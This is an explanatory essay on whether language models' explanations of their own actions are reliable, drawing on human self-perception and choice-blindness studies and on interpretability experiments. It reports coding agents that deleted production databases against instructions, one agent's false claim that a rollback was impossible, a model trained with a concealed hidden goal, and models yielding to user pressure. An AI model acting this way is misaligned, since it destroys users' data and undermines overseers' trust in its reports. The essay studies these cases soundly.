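# How language models explain what they have just done, and whether asking in a fresh context helps

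## What happens when a model is asked about something it has just done?

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the program predicts well what comes next in a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A model that can also run commands, edit files or operate other software is called an agent. People who work with agents often ask them to explain what they have done. The reply is a self-report, which here means any statement by a model about its own actions, reasons, goals or tendencies. It reads much like eyewitness testimony, and how much weight it deserves depends on what information the model had when it wrote it.

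In a well-known example from July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build applications by describing them in ordinary language. Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's social media posts that the agent wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when nobody should change the working system. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had run commands without authorization, panicked in response to empty queries (apparently, database searches that returned nothing), and broken an explicit instruction to wait for human approval. Tom's Hardware quotes the word "panicked" from the agent's message. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved version, would not work. He then recovered the data himself.

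The tone of the questioning probably mattered too. The software engineer Sean Goedecke read through Lemkin's posts and points out in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin berated the agent and even asked it for a grovelling letter of apology to Replit's support staff. Asking for an apology presumes that the agent did something wrong.

*'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) reports on a coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes and then apologized.

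### How the model produces its answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is the text it can read when it produces its next output. At each step, the model runs the context through a stack of layers (a forward pass) to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one token from those probabilities, and the software appends it to the context before the next step. A paragraph of explanation takes a hundred or more of these steps.

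An agent's actions come out of the same loop. To delete a database, for example, the model generates a command as tokens, and the surrounding software recognizes the command, executes it and adds the result to the context as text. The full sequence of messages, reasoning and actions in one conversation or run is called the transcript. When the user asks "why did you do that?", the software adds the question to the end of the transcript. The model then reads a document in which an assistant deleted a database and a user is now angry about it, and writes what comes next. No process that kept the reasons for the deletion has been running in the meantime.

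Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its standard programming interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's application sends the entire conversation again with every request. A newer option stores the conversation on the company's servers for a few minutes between requests instead. According to the same documentation, developers can write the earlier assistant messages themselves. A model can therefore be asked to explain something it never did.

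Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, concludes that any explanation a model gives of its answer is a separate computation, a further forward pass that takes the answer as part of its input. Nothing guarantees that this second computation uses whatever produced the answer. It may, but it may also construct a plausible story from the answer alone.

### Where the answer can come from

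A model can draw much of a self-report from the visible text. The Replit agent needed no access to its own workings to report that it had run database commands without permission, because the commands and the instruction against them were presumably both in its context. A model can also make inferences from the text. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini whether its sampling temperature was high or low. Temperature controls how randomly each token is drawn, and the model has no direct access to it. At a low setting, Gemini reasoned that its responses had been consistent and not very creative, and correctly answered that the temperature was low. An outsider with the same text could have reasoned the same way. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) repeated the test with more prompts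 and found that models judging their own temperature did no better than models judging another's. A request for a "crazy" sentence often led a model to report a high temperature when the setting was low, so the model was inferring temperature from the style of the text even when that style was misleading.

The model may also draw on internal activations from earlier tokens. These are lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token, and later tokens can use them through an operation called attention. The activations computed while the model wrote a deletion command are therefore available when it answers a question about the command, whether the software kept them in memory or recomputed them from the same text. They can contain information that the text does not show. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes Claude writing a rhyming couplet whose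 first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations already represented "rabbit" as the word to end on, and when the researchers suppressed that concept, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. It is less clear whether a later self-report uses such activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some models do use them in certain tests but calls the capacity highly unreliable. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that a simple statistical probe of the input matched the models' performance in the tests it studied.

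The rest of a model's explanation comes from general knowledge. Training data contain many accounts by people of why they did things, and much writing about how AI assistants behave. A model can produce a plausible account from those patterns without using any information about the case at hand. Comșa and Shanahan describe an example in which Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants, then listed six steps in its creative process, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. Anthropic found another example in arithmetic. Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that works out the last digit exactly. When asked how it got 95, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do them without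 such a guide. Knowledge acquired in training can still be correct. Lindsey notes that a model may accurately describe itself as a transformer (the standard design for language models) because its training taught it to, without inspecting its own architecture.

"Panicked" is hard to place among these. The empty queries may well have been in the transcript, and a person who saw empty results during a freeze and then did something rash might say afterwards that they had panicked. That is enough to explain the word. An internal state loosely like alarm could also have preceded the deletion and left a trace that influenced the later answer, but we can't tell from the agent's message alone.

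Eftekharizadeh designed an experiment around this difficulty, using 2,116 multiple-choice questions and three fairly small models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each question appeared once as it was and once with an added sentence saying that a domain expert had settled on a particular option, which was always wrong. With the added sentence, the models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When Eftekharizadeh asked why they had chosen it, the models attributed the choice to the expert in between 0.4 and 6.4 percent of their explanations, depending on the model. The sentence about the expert was still in the context, so a missing record does not explain why the models left it out.

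Two accounts fit these figures equally well. The computation behind the explanation may not have used the expert's opinion at all, or it may have used the opinion without the explanation mentioning it. Reading more explanations cannot settle which is right, so Eftekharizadeh intervened on the models' internals in three ways. In the three main models, none of the apparently favourable results held up against the control designed for it. A fourth, smaller model passed on one measure, but the intervention there was several times larger than its controls, which makes the comparison less clear. Eftekharizadeh leaves the question open because the tests neither established nor ruled out access to the real cause.

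### Four questions inside one

"Explain what happened" can ask for at least four different things, and an answer to one easily passes for an answer to another.

When an agent is asked what it did, the transcript is nearly enough to settle the answer. It records the commands and their results, so anyone can compare the agent's summary with it line by line. But some applications cut or compress a long history before the model reads it, and some consequences of an action never appear in the conversation.

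"Why did you do it?" is a question about causes, that is, about what would have had to be different for the action not to occur. Lemkin's agent pointed to the empty queries. Testing that explanation would require restarting the session many times from just before the deletion, with the queries returning data in half of the runs, and comparing how often the agent deleted the database in each half. Many runs are necessary because sampling is random. The same transcript might lead to a deletion in one run and a harmless query in the next, in which case chance is part of the explanation. An agent that writes out a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or action, provides more evidence, although that text may not name the real causes either. According to Fortune, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and production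 databases, better rollback, and a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking live code. These remedies did not depend on the agent's explanation, since they would be sensible whether or not anything resembling panic had occurred.

A model asked about something it has just done can judge whether the action was right by comparing it with the rules in its context, and models do this fluently. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* identifies the agent as the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, asked the agent to explain its actions, and Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reproduces part of what he called a written confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of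 verifying, run a destructive action nobody requested, and not read the cloud provider's documentation. Nearly all of this judges the deletion rather than explaining it. The agent also said it was trying to "fix" a mismatch in login credentials, which bears on the cause but doesn't explain why it chose deletion when it could have stopped and asked.

When a model is asked what it generally aims for, its answer covers many situations, most of which have not happened yet, and a single transcript is only one sample. An agent that deletes data during a freeze may have lost track of the freeze in a long context, thought the freeze covered code but not data, or given finishing the task more weight than obeying the restriction. The transcript is compatible with all three explanations, but the agent's later behavior would differ depending on which is true.

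### Rationalization, lying and error

A false self-report can have several causes, and lying is the one that takes the most evidence to establish. Press coverage of the Replit case was quick to call it lying. Tom's Hardware wrote that the agent had "lied" and had apparently tried to cover up what it did, and Lemkin told Fortune that all AIs lie.

The agent's statement about the rollback looks like a plain error. According to Replit's quick-start documentation, which The Stack quotes, a rollback reverts database changes along with everything else. Nothing suggests that the agent had the correct information and withheld it. Lemkin allowed that it might have made the answer up or been unaware of the recovery options.

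To lie, a speaker must have the truth available and assert something else in order to mislead. Showing that a model lied therefore requires evidence that its internal information conflicts with what it states. Anthropic has described a case close to this, in which researchers trained a variant of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of appealing to the biases of the automated raters used in its training. The model tended not to reveal the goal when asked directly, but the researchers found internal features that corresponded to it. Fortune's account of the Replit agent includes no such evidence.

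Post-hoc rationalization means constructing a reason to fit an action already taken, then presenting it as the reason the action was taken. It differs from a lie because the model need not be hiding the real cause, and may have no usable representation of it. It also differs from a plain error because the fault lies in how the reason was produced, and the reason itself can still be true. If the empty queries did set off the deletion, the agent's explanation would be correct on that point and might still be a rationalization. An account that describes, with apparent sincerity, a choice or reason that did not exist as described is usually called confabulation. Claude's story about carrying the one is an example. Another of Anthropic's examples roughly fits too. Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no trace of any such calculation inside the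 model. All of these look alike in the text because each appears as a fluent first-person statement.

Researchers who compare a model's behaviour with its self-reports usually want two independent pieces of evidence about its goal, and they grow more confident when the two agree. But if the model based its report on reading that behaviour, the two would be expected to agree whatever its goal was, so the report adds little evidence.

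## How do people explain their own recent actions?

Social psychologists have argued since the 1960s about whether people, too, explain their actions by looking at them from the outside. In papers from 1967 and 1972, Daryl Bem proposed that they often do. According to his self-perception theory, people learn their attitudes partly by noticing what they did, and in what circumstances, and inferring what someone who acts that way must think. EBSCO's reference article *Self-perception theory (SPT)* gives the example of someone who tries pistachio ice cream with no outside reason to do so and concludes from how much they ate that they like it. The theory applies when internal cues are weak or ambiguous. A person with a bad toothache knows it hurts without noticing that they are holding their jaw, but someone with no firm opinion of a colleague may well infer one from how often they have avoided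 having lunch with him.

### One dollar or twenty

Bem offered his theory as an alternative to cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger had proposed in 1957. Festinger held that two conflicting thoughts, such as "I found this dull" and "I told someone it was fun", produce discomfort that people try to relieve. People can't take back what they have said, so their opinion is usually easier to change.

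In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) reasoned that when people say something they believe is untrue, the pressure to change their opinion should depend on D/(D + C), where D is the sum of the thoughts that clash with the statement and C is the sum of those that fit it. A payment adds to C because it gives them a good reason for having made the statement. A larger payment should therefore change their opinion less.

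They tested this on 71 male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour putting spools onto a tray and emptying it, then another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then pretended that an assistant had failed to turn up, and offered some students one dollar and others twenty to tell the next participant, actually an undergraduate working for the experimenters, that the tasks had been fun. A control group skipped this step. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know which group each student was in asked him to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable). The control group averaged −0.45 and the students paid twenty dollars averaged much the same, −0.05. The students paid one dollar averaged +1.35.

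Bem could explain these ratings without assuming that the students felt any discomfort. An observer who hears a student praise a dull task for twenty dollars will attribute the praise to the money, but if the student got only one dollar, the observer may conclude that he meant it. Bem described the experiment to people who had not taken part, and their guesses about the students' attitudes followed the same pattern as the students' own ratings. In a passage that the encyclopedia article *Self perception theory* quotes, he suggested that when people in dissonance experiments state their attitudes, they may be judging themselves as they would judge another person. The match shows that the students could have arrived at their ratings through this kind of inference, but not that they did.

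The original result is also less reliable than its fame suggests. Festinger and Carlsmith discarded the data of eleven students who had become suspicious, refused the money or departed from the script, which left only 20 in each group. Seven of the eleven came from the one-dollar group and none from the control group. Two of those seven had told the woman that the experiment was really boring. People who resist like this seem unlikely to talk themselves into enjoying the pegs, so leaving them out may have raised the one-dollar group's average.

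### What could tell the two theories apart

Both theories predict most of the classic results, but only dissonance theory requires people to feel uncomfortable. In 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested whether discomfort matters by giving participants a placebo pill before they wrote an essay against their own views. They told some participants that the pill would make them tense, others that it would relax them, and the rest that it would do nothing. Among participants who had a free choice about writing the essay, those who expected the pill to make them tense did not change their attitudes. They could blame the pill for any tension they felt, so they didn't need to change their attitudes to relieve it. Self-perception theory doesn't explain why expectations about the pill would matter.

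People who are paid to do something they already enjoy may infer that they are doing it for the money, and lose interest. This finding favors self-perception theory instead. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Self-Perception Theory* notes that dissonance theory cannot explain it, presumably because being paid for something one likes causes no discomfort. In 1977, Russell Fazio, Zanna and Cooper proposed a compromise in which self-perception applies when people argue for a position close to their own, and dissonance applies when they argue for one they reject.

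Both experiments by Zanna and Cooper's group were small, with ten or fewer people per condition, which was normal in this literature. A table of past studies in Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), *When Replication Fails*, lists 70 participants in seven conditions for the pill experiment and 48 in six for the 1977 experiment.

### A replication with nearly 5,000 people

By then most researchers had switched from varying the payment to varying the participants' freedom. They had people write an essay against their own opinion, after either reminding them that they could refuse or simply telling them to write it. They typically found that people who felt free to refuse changed their minds more.

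Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated this design with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based their version on a 1983 experiment with 30 participants and a very large reported effect, 2.4 standard deviations. Most laboratories asked students to argue for higher tuition fees. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other policies. Students rated their support for the policy from 1 to 9, and in nearly all the laboratories they had also done so at least a week earlier.

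| Average rating in Vaidis and colleagues | Essay for the policy, reminded they could refuse | Essay for the policy, told to write | Neutral essay, reminded they could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to refuse | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support before the essay | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support after the essay | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Felt uncomfortable | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

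The reminder made students feel freer to refuse but did not affect their attitudes. Writing an essay arguing for the policy made students about a quarter of a standard deviation more favourable to it than writing on a neutral topic did, though on average they still opposed it.

Both theories have trouble explaining this result. Dissonance theorists had expected free choice to matter because it removes an excuse for writing the essay. Self-perception theory also predicts that choice will matter, since an observer learns little about a writer's opinion from an essay written on orders. An older explanation, self-persuasion, fits the result better, because people who spend time thinking up arguments may find some of them convincing whether or not they chose the task. Festinger and Carlsmith cite two earlier studies in which people who improvised a speech against their own views changed their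 opinions more than people who heard one or read one out. Self-persuasion does not easily explain why paying people one dollar would change their opinions more than paying them twenty, but the replication did not vary payment, so that comparison still rests on the older and smaller experiments.

Vaidis and colleagues think the feelings their participants reported count against self-perception, which involves no discomfort or conflict. But I would expect such feelings to accompany the essay whatever changed the writers' minds. In the team's exploratory analysis, discomfort did not account for the essay's effect. Among students who had been reminded that they could refuse, those who felt worse were less favourable to the policy afterwards. The team warns that it did not design the study to test the role of feelings.

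Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that the students in the replication who were simply told to write still felt moderately free, perhaps free enough to experience dissonance. Sleegers and colleagues, who include the leaders of the replication, answered that nine earlier studies had reported even higher ratings of freedom in the equivalent group, and researchers had counted those studies as support for dissonance theory. Another group of critics reanalysed the data and found that essay writers who felt freer also changed their opinions more. But this correlation might arise because people with strong opinions feel less free when arguing against them and are also harder to persuade. Sleegers and colleagues accept that some scepticism about their result is warranted, and do not claim to have disproved dissonance theory. Still, support for the idea that free choice drives the change now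 comes from small studies whose finding the one very large study failed to confirm.

### Reasons for choosing stockings

For a review published in 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked two leading dissonance researchers, Elliot Aronson and Philip Zimbardo, whether participants ever described reducing dissonance when asked why they had acted as they did. Neither could recall many such descriptions. Aronson's participants typically found the theory plausible and thought that many others had reasoned that way, but didn't think they had done so themselves. Nisbett and Wilson took this as a sign that people cannot observe the process. Given the failed replication, it is also possible that some of those participants were right and the process did not occur.

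In their best-known demonstration, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by in a shop to judge which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain a choice by applying a general theory about what causes that sort of choice, which may happen to be right, rather than by remembering how they made it.

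Nisbett tested this more directly with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job, in which the researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, then said how much each detail had affected each judgment. Other people, who had never seen the file, guessed the effects from a one-line description of each detail. The readers' reports correlated with the outsiders' guesses at 0.77 to 0.99. For intelligence, both were accurate, correlating with the true effects at 0.94 and 0.98 respectively. For the other three judgments, the readers' reports had almost no positive correlation with the true effects (−0.31 to 0.14), and the outsiders did about as badly.

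Nisbett and Wilson concluded from this that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than what an observer with a general description could produce. Researchers made the same kind of comparison when they asked models to judge their own sampling temperature and that of other models.

The stockings are weaker evidence than the job file. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers might hold off choosing until they have seen the later items. A shopper who examines the pairs from left to right, and keeps the latest one unless it feels worse than the one before, will tend to choose the rightmost pair. But position affected only the order of the comparisons. The shopper still chose by comparing the fabric, and in that sense can truthfully deny having chosen by position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptical readings of the case are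 wrong about what introspection should be expected to reveal. The pairs were identical, though, so any shopper who reported a difference in quality was still wrong about that.

A broader disagreement is about how people are questioned. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats the dispute between Nisbett and Wilson and their critics Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon as typical of the polarized views on introspection. Ericsson and Simon argued that people can usefully report what they are attending to while they work on a task, but that their reports become less trustworthy when they explain their reasons afterwards. The two sides are closer than this suggests, because Nisbett and Wilson did not claim that people could never be accurate. Their own studies concerned questions asked seconds or minutes after the event.

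### Defending a choice one did not make

In the stockings study, an experimenter can find the true cause only by comparing many shoppers, but Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues found a way to show that a single explanation was wrong. In an experiment published in 2005, they showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, according to the summary in Wu (2026), *Aligning to Illusions*. When they didn't notice, they explained the choice they had supposedly made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the substituted face had. Those details could not have been reasons for the original choice. Johansson and Hall called the effect choice blindness.

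They later tried the same method on opinions, which people might be expected to know better. Participants filled in a survey about moral questions on a clipboard that secretly replaced some of the statements with their opposites, then explained their answers aloud. According to Wu, participants detected between 33 and 50 percent of the altered items. That is well above the figure for faces, but people still often defended the reverse of what they had just said about a contested issue. The team also altered answers to a political survey.

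Wu ran a version closer to the work of people paid to rate AI answers. Fifty online participants read pairs of answers, picked the better one and wrote down why. In four trials per participant, the page asking for the explanation showed the rejected answer and labeled it as their choice. Participants objected in only 9 percent of these trials. One participant compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that connected the name with the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, the same person praised it as specific and accurate.

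The detection rate may miss people who noticed a swap but did not report it. In a final questionnaire, nine of Wu's participants described the swaps although they had not objected to any. Others never reported a swap but gave reasons that fitted their original answer, which suggests that they remembered something of it. People may also keep quiet out of politeness, or because a paid task gives them little reason to complain. These doubts affect the percentage more than the basic finding, since a person who invents praise for an answer they rejected has still given a false account of their choice.

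The false account can also change what people prefer afterwards. In a follow-up with faces, participants saw the same pairs again and became more likely to choose the face they had first rejected but had been told they chose. Wu notes that altering people's political answers also shifted their voting intentions. This fits Bem's theory well, because people seem to treat a choice as evidence of their taste even when they never made it. Having just thought up reasons in favour of the face could also shift their preference.

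### When one answer supplies the next

One answer can shape a later one even when nobody is tricked. Jack Feldman and John Lynch argued in 1988 that a survey can create the attitudes it appears to measure, an effect they called self-generated validity. Suppose a researcher asks a resident how often she would use a planned bus route, and then whether she supports building it. If she has never thought about the route, she has no existing opinion to report. She makes up an estimate for the first question, perhaps twice a week, and infers from it that she presumably supports the route. The researcher then finds that expected use predicts support, although she hadn't connected the two until she took the survey.

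According to Feldman and Lynch, an earlier answer should shape a later one only if it still comes readily to mind and seems more relevant to the later question than anything else the person thinks of. Someone who has campaigned against the route for years will have other things to base the later answer on. For everyone else, agreement between the two answers is poor evidence that either reflects an opinion they already held.

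Researchers can try to weaken the link by separating the questions. To get frank answers, Festinger and Carlsmith told their students that the final interview belonged to a different study, which the psychology department was running to improve its experiments. But a student still remembers what he said in the previous room.

### What carries over to a language model

The parts of these theories that require only a visible record and general knowledge apply most easily to language models. A model asked about its last action has that action in its context, much as Bem's observers had a description of the experiment. It has also learned from human writing the same stock explanations that Nisbett and Wilson's participants relied on, which is how Claude learned to describe carrying the one. A model's earlier answer also easily meets Feldman and Lynch's conditions, because the model can read it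 word for word until the software cuts or compresses the history, and it is often the most relevant text available for the next question.

A model may give consistent answers without any discomfort, simply because what a speaker says next in the text it learned from usually fits what they said before. An observer could not tell the difference from the consistency alone. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemma 2 model to simulate the participants of three classic experiments, including the one with the pegs. They wrote the theories of Festinger, Bem and a third psychologist, Aronson, as sequences of questions for the model to answer before it acted. All three versions reproduced the human pattern of attitude change, but the researchers had adjusted the simulations by hand until they behaved stably, so this is weak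 evidence about which theory is right about people. The version with no such questions showed no attitude change in any experiment, so the model did not reproduce the effect just from playing a participant. However, this result comes from one fairly old model, and in a separate experiment GPT-4o's stated opinions did shift after it had written an essay.

People's memory of what they said can be less reliable than a transcript in some ways and more reliable in others. It can shift towards a person's present view. After George Goethals and Richard Reckman had high-school students discuss school busing with a confederate who argued against their position, the students misremembered their original opinions as close to their new ones. A model can quote an earlier statement exactly from the transcript. But a person whose answer has been swapped may still remember the original, as some of Wu's participants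 apparently did. If a developer replaces a model's earlier answer in the transcript, the software computes the activations afresh from the altered text, so they retain nothing of the original answer. The model can then detect the swap only if the surrounding text reveals it, or if the new answer is unlike anything the model would have written.

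## Does a model know which choices were its own?

A language model that is told it made a different choice from the one it actually made can usually check the claim against its transcript. Wu found that human raters objected to only 9 percent of swapped choices, and also ran a similar test on language models to see whether they would object.

In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 read pairs of answers from a public dataset, picked the better answer in each pair and gave its reasons. The user then falsely told the model that it had preferred the other answer, and asked what made that one stronger. The model objected in 99 of 100 cases, as Wu had expected, because its first reply was still in the conversation. In a case where the model accepted the false claim, it had first picked answer B for moving the conversation towards practical steps and dismissed A as repetitive. After the user said it had preferred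 A, it praised A as focused and clear and called B a confusing tangent.

The main experiment tested fifteen models from eight companies, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. None of the fifteen is a current flagship. Each model judged 200 pairs of responses in three conditions, and its first reply and reasons stayed in the context. In the calm misattribution condition, the user said "Great, so you preferred Response A" to a model that had picked B. The control used the same words with the right letter. In the pressure condition, the user named the choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. GPT-4o-mini classified each reply as resisting or giving in. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the replies again as a check and agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 95.8 percent of the misattribution trials.

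Nine models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six in 4.1 to 33.0 percent. But even models that reliably corrected the user about which answer they had chosen would abandon that answer when the user disagreed with it. The median rate of giving in to disagreement was 91.4 percent across thirteen models. A coding error invalidated this condition for the other two.

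Wu then repeated the misattribution with first replies that gave only a letter, without reasons. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models. It rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent in DeepSeek-R1, the only model behind the abstract's claim of blindness surging to over 50 percent. Six models still caught nearly every false attribution, and acceptance fell in one model.

### Blindness or politeness

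A model, like a person, can go along with a false statement about its choice without losing track of what it chose. In Wu's 200 swapped trials, the human raters' reasons clearly described the substituted answer in only 42. Their reasons fitted the answer they had really picked in 69 trials and were too vague to match to either answer in 71. Language models did most of this sorting, with manual checks, so the exact counts are uncertain, but clear confabulation seems to have been much rarer than failure to object.

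There is even less reason to assume that the models were blind to the conflict. When a model's first reply was a bare "B", that letter was still in its context when the user said it had preferred A, so it had the information needed to detect the conflict. It may have failed to compare the two, or it may have detected the conflict and answered anyway, because the user had asked about A's strengths and training rewards models for giving users what they ask for. In either case, written reasons should make the model less likely to accept the user's claim, because they add text that conflicts with it and make it harder to argue for A without contradicting what the model has just written.

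The high rate of giving in under pressure makes politeness a plausible explanation but doesn't prove it. A model asked to reconsider can change its mind without being wrong about what it chose earlier. Wu also reports that models with more of one weakness tended to have less of the other, which would be unexpected if a general tendency to please explained both. However, most models gave in to pressure so often that there was little variation to compare.

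After a model has gone along with the false attribution, the user could ask which letter it gave in its first reply. If the model answers "B", it had the information all along. Wu's conversations end before this question could be asked. A chain of thought might also show whether the model noticed the mismatch, but Wu removed that text for the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. The removal may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1 changed so much, since it had presumably reasoned about each pair before giving its letter and could no longer read that reasoning when the user misdescribed the choice.

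Models were also more likely to accept the false attribution when their original preference was weak, but Wu measures strength indirectly. Wu counts a preference as strong if it matches the dataset's human label and weak if it doesn't, and Wu's participants agreed with those labels only 56.1 percent of the time. A model that disagrees with the label may be quite sure of its choice. It may also have made a mistake, and some of what Wu counts as blindness could be the model rereading the pair after the user's message and finding the other answer better.

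A model that objects to the user's claim has shown only that it used its transcript. Wu suggests that some models check the claim against their written reasons, while the six that did well with only a letter reread the two answers. Those six could have done just as well by comparing the letters. Another reader with the same transcript could have caught every one of these errors, so a test of whether a model knows anything more about its choices has to keep the choice out of the text.

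### A number chosen in secret

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, did this with a guessing game played by Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect as they run. The prompt listed ten numbered options and instructed the model to choose one secretly and respond only with "DONE". The experimental software then wrote "DONE" in the model's turn. Later, the user asked which option the model had chosen. Shkolnikov read off the probability that the model assigned to each of the ten possible answers, rather than sampling a reply. The answers were spread across the ten options.

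The models answered consistently when the secret choice was in their context. When the prompt said "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", they gave about 99.9 percent of the probability to 8. Each option also had a two-digit value, and when the user asked for that value instead of the option's number, both models got it right in all 160 cases. In another version, Shkolnikov let the sampling procedure pick an option and wrote the result into the conversation. The models' later answers matched that option in about 99 percent of separate continuations of the conversation.

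A range of answers alone would not show that the models had failed to choose, because a group of people who had each secretly picked a number would also give a range. But people remember their choices, whereas a model with fixed parameters computes its activations from the tokens in its context. Suppose that one run of the game ends with the answer 3 and another with 7. Until the software draws the answer, the two contexts contain the same tokens, so the activations and the probabilities of the ten answers are also the same. The model therefore cannot have settled on 3 in the first run and 7 in the second, because that would require some difference between the runs before the draw.

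The software wrote "DONE", but that doesn't affect this argument, because the token would be the same if the model had written it. Rounding differences on real hardware could in principle make two runs diverge slightly. Shkolnikov avoids this by saving the model's state at a given point in the game and starting each later question from that copy.

Shkolnikov uses the result to question a study by Yifan Luo and colleagues, who had interrupted similar games at several points to ask for the secret. The answers changed as the game went on, and Luo and colleagues concluded that the model's belief about the secret was drifting. In Shkolnikov's tests, the answers drifted similarly when nobody had given the models a secret, but hardly at all when the prompt contained one. Each new question adds tokens, which can change which answer is most likely even if the model never had a belief about the secret.

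The argument rules out only a choice that differs from run to run. If a model answered 7 every time, it might have settled on 7 when told to choose or worked it out only when asked, and the transcripts would not show which. Researchers would have to look inside the model, as Anthropic did when it found a planned rhyme in Claude's activations. That plan was real, but it came from the text of the first line and would be there in every run with the same text. Shkolnikov accepts that models can hold such representations.

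A model that writes a chain of thought could also make a real choice by writing "I'll take 7" before it replies "DONE". The choice lasts as long as the software leaves the note in the context. If the software deletes the note before the next question, the model is in the same position as one that never chose.

The same reasoning applies when an agent deletes a database in one run and does something harmless in another, with identical transcripts up to that point. The agent is wrong if it attributes the difference to something equally present in both runs. Such a factor can help explain why deletion was likely, and resampling could test whether it does, but only the random draw explains why the deletion happened this time.

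Models will still supply a reason. Shkolnikov asked them to complete a sentence beginning "I chose index", followed by the number and a reason. After sampling had picked an option, the models explained that option. In a control, the prompt supplied both the choice and a reason for it, that the option was even-numbered, and the models gave that reason. They can report a reason that is in the text, but when they give one that isn't, a fluent explanation does not show that the reason existed before the choice.

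### Adding a concept to the activations

The secret-choice game leaves nothing in the transcript to distinguish one choice from another. Most real choices produce text, and the activations computed just before that text contain information about what the model was likely to write. A model might use those activations to judge whether it would have written a given sentence in its own turn. Testing this requires changing the activations without changing the words.

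In concept injection, a researcher adds a known pattern to a model's activations and checks the model's report against it. To find a pattern for bread, Lindsey records the model's activations just before it replies to "Tell me about bread", then subtracts the average of its activations for other words. The result is a list of numbers, or vector, that roughly represents bread. Lindsey then adds this vector to the activations at one layer while the model processes unrelated text. If h is the original list of activations at that layer, v is the concept vector and α is the chosen strength, the model continues with h + αv.

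Lindsey applied this to prefilling, which means placing text in a model's own turn so that the model appears to have written it. The model was given a sentence and told to reply with the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey prefilled the reply with a random word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that or it was an accident. Models typically called it an accident. But when Lindsey injected the concept of bread while the model was processing the sentence, before the prefilled word, Claude Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended. It also made up a story about why bread had come to mind.

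Lindsey repeated this with 50 combinations of sentence and word and included two controls. One injected an unrelated concept instead of the matching one, to make sure that a disturbance alone did not explain the change. The other injected the matching concept after the prefilled word, while the model was reading the question about it. This did not have a similar effect, so the model's state before the prefilled word was what mattered. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and many other Claude models showed it to some degree.

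A model could recognize a foreign word in two ways. It could reread the sentence and work out what it would have said, or it could use the prediction it had computed before the word appeared. Lindsey thinks the experiment points to the second, but notes that there is a continuum between them. The injection might also have changed how the model represented the sentence, so that bread seemed a natural response when the model reconsidered what the sentence called to mind. The model could still copy out the sentence in such trials, which makes it less likely that the injection had simply overwritten the text, but a model can copy a sentence correctly while associating it with something new.

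On either account, the model is judging whether it was likely to say the word. This likelihood is good evidence of authorship when the prefilled word is as odd as "bread", but it would be much weaker evidence if someone replaced the model's reply with another it might easily have given. A model might also deny producing a word that it did produce, because sampling sometimes draws an improbable one.

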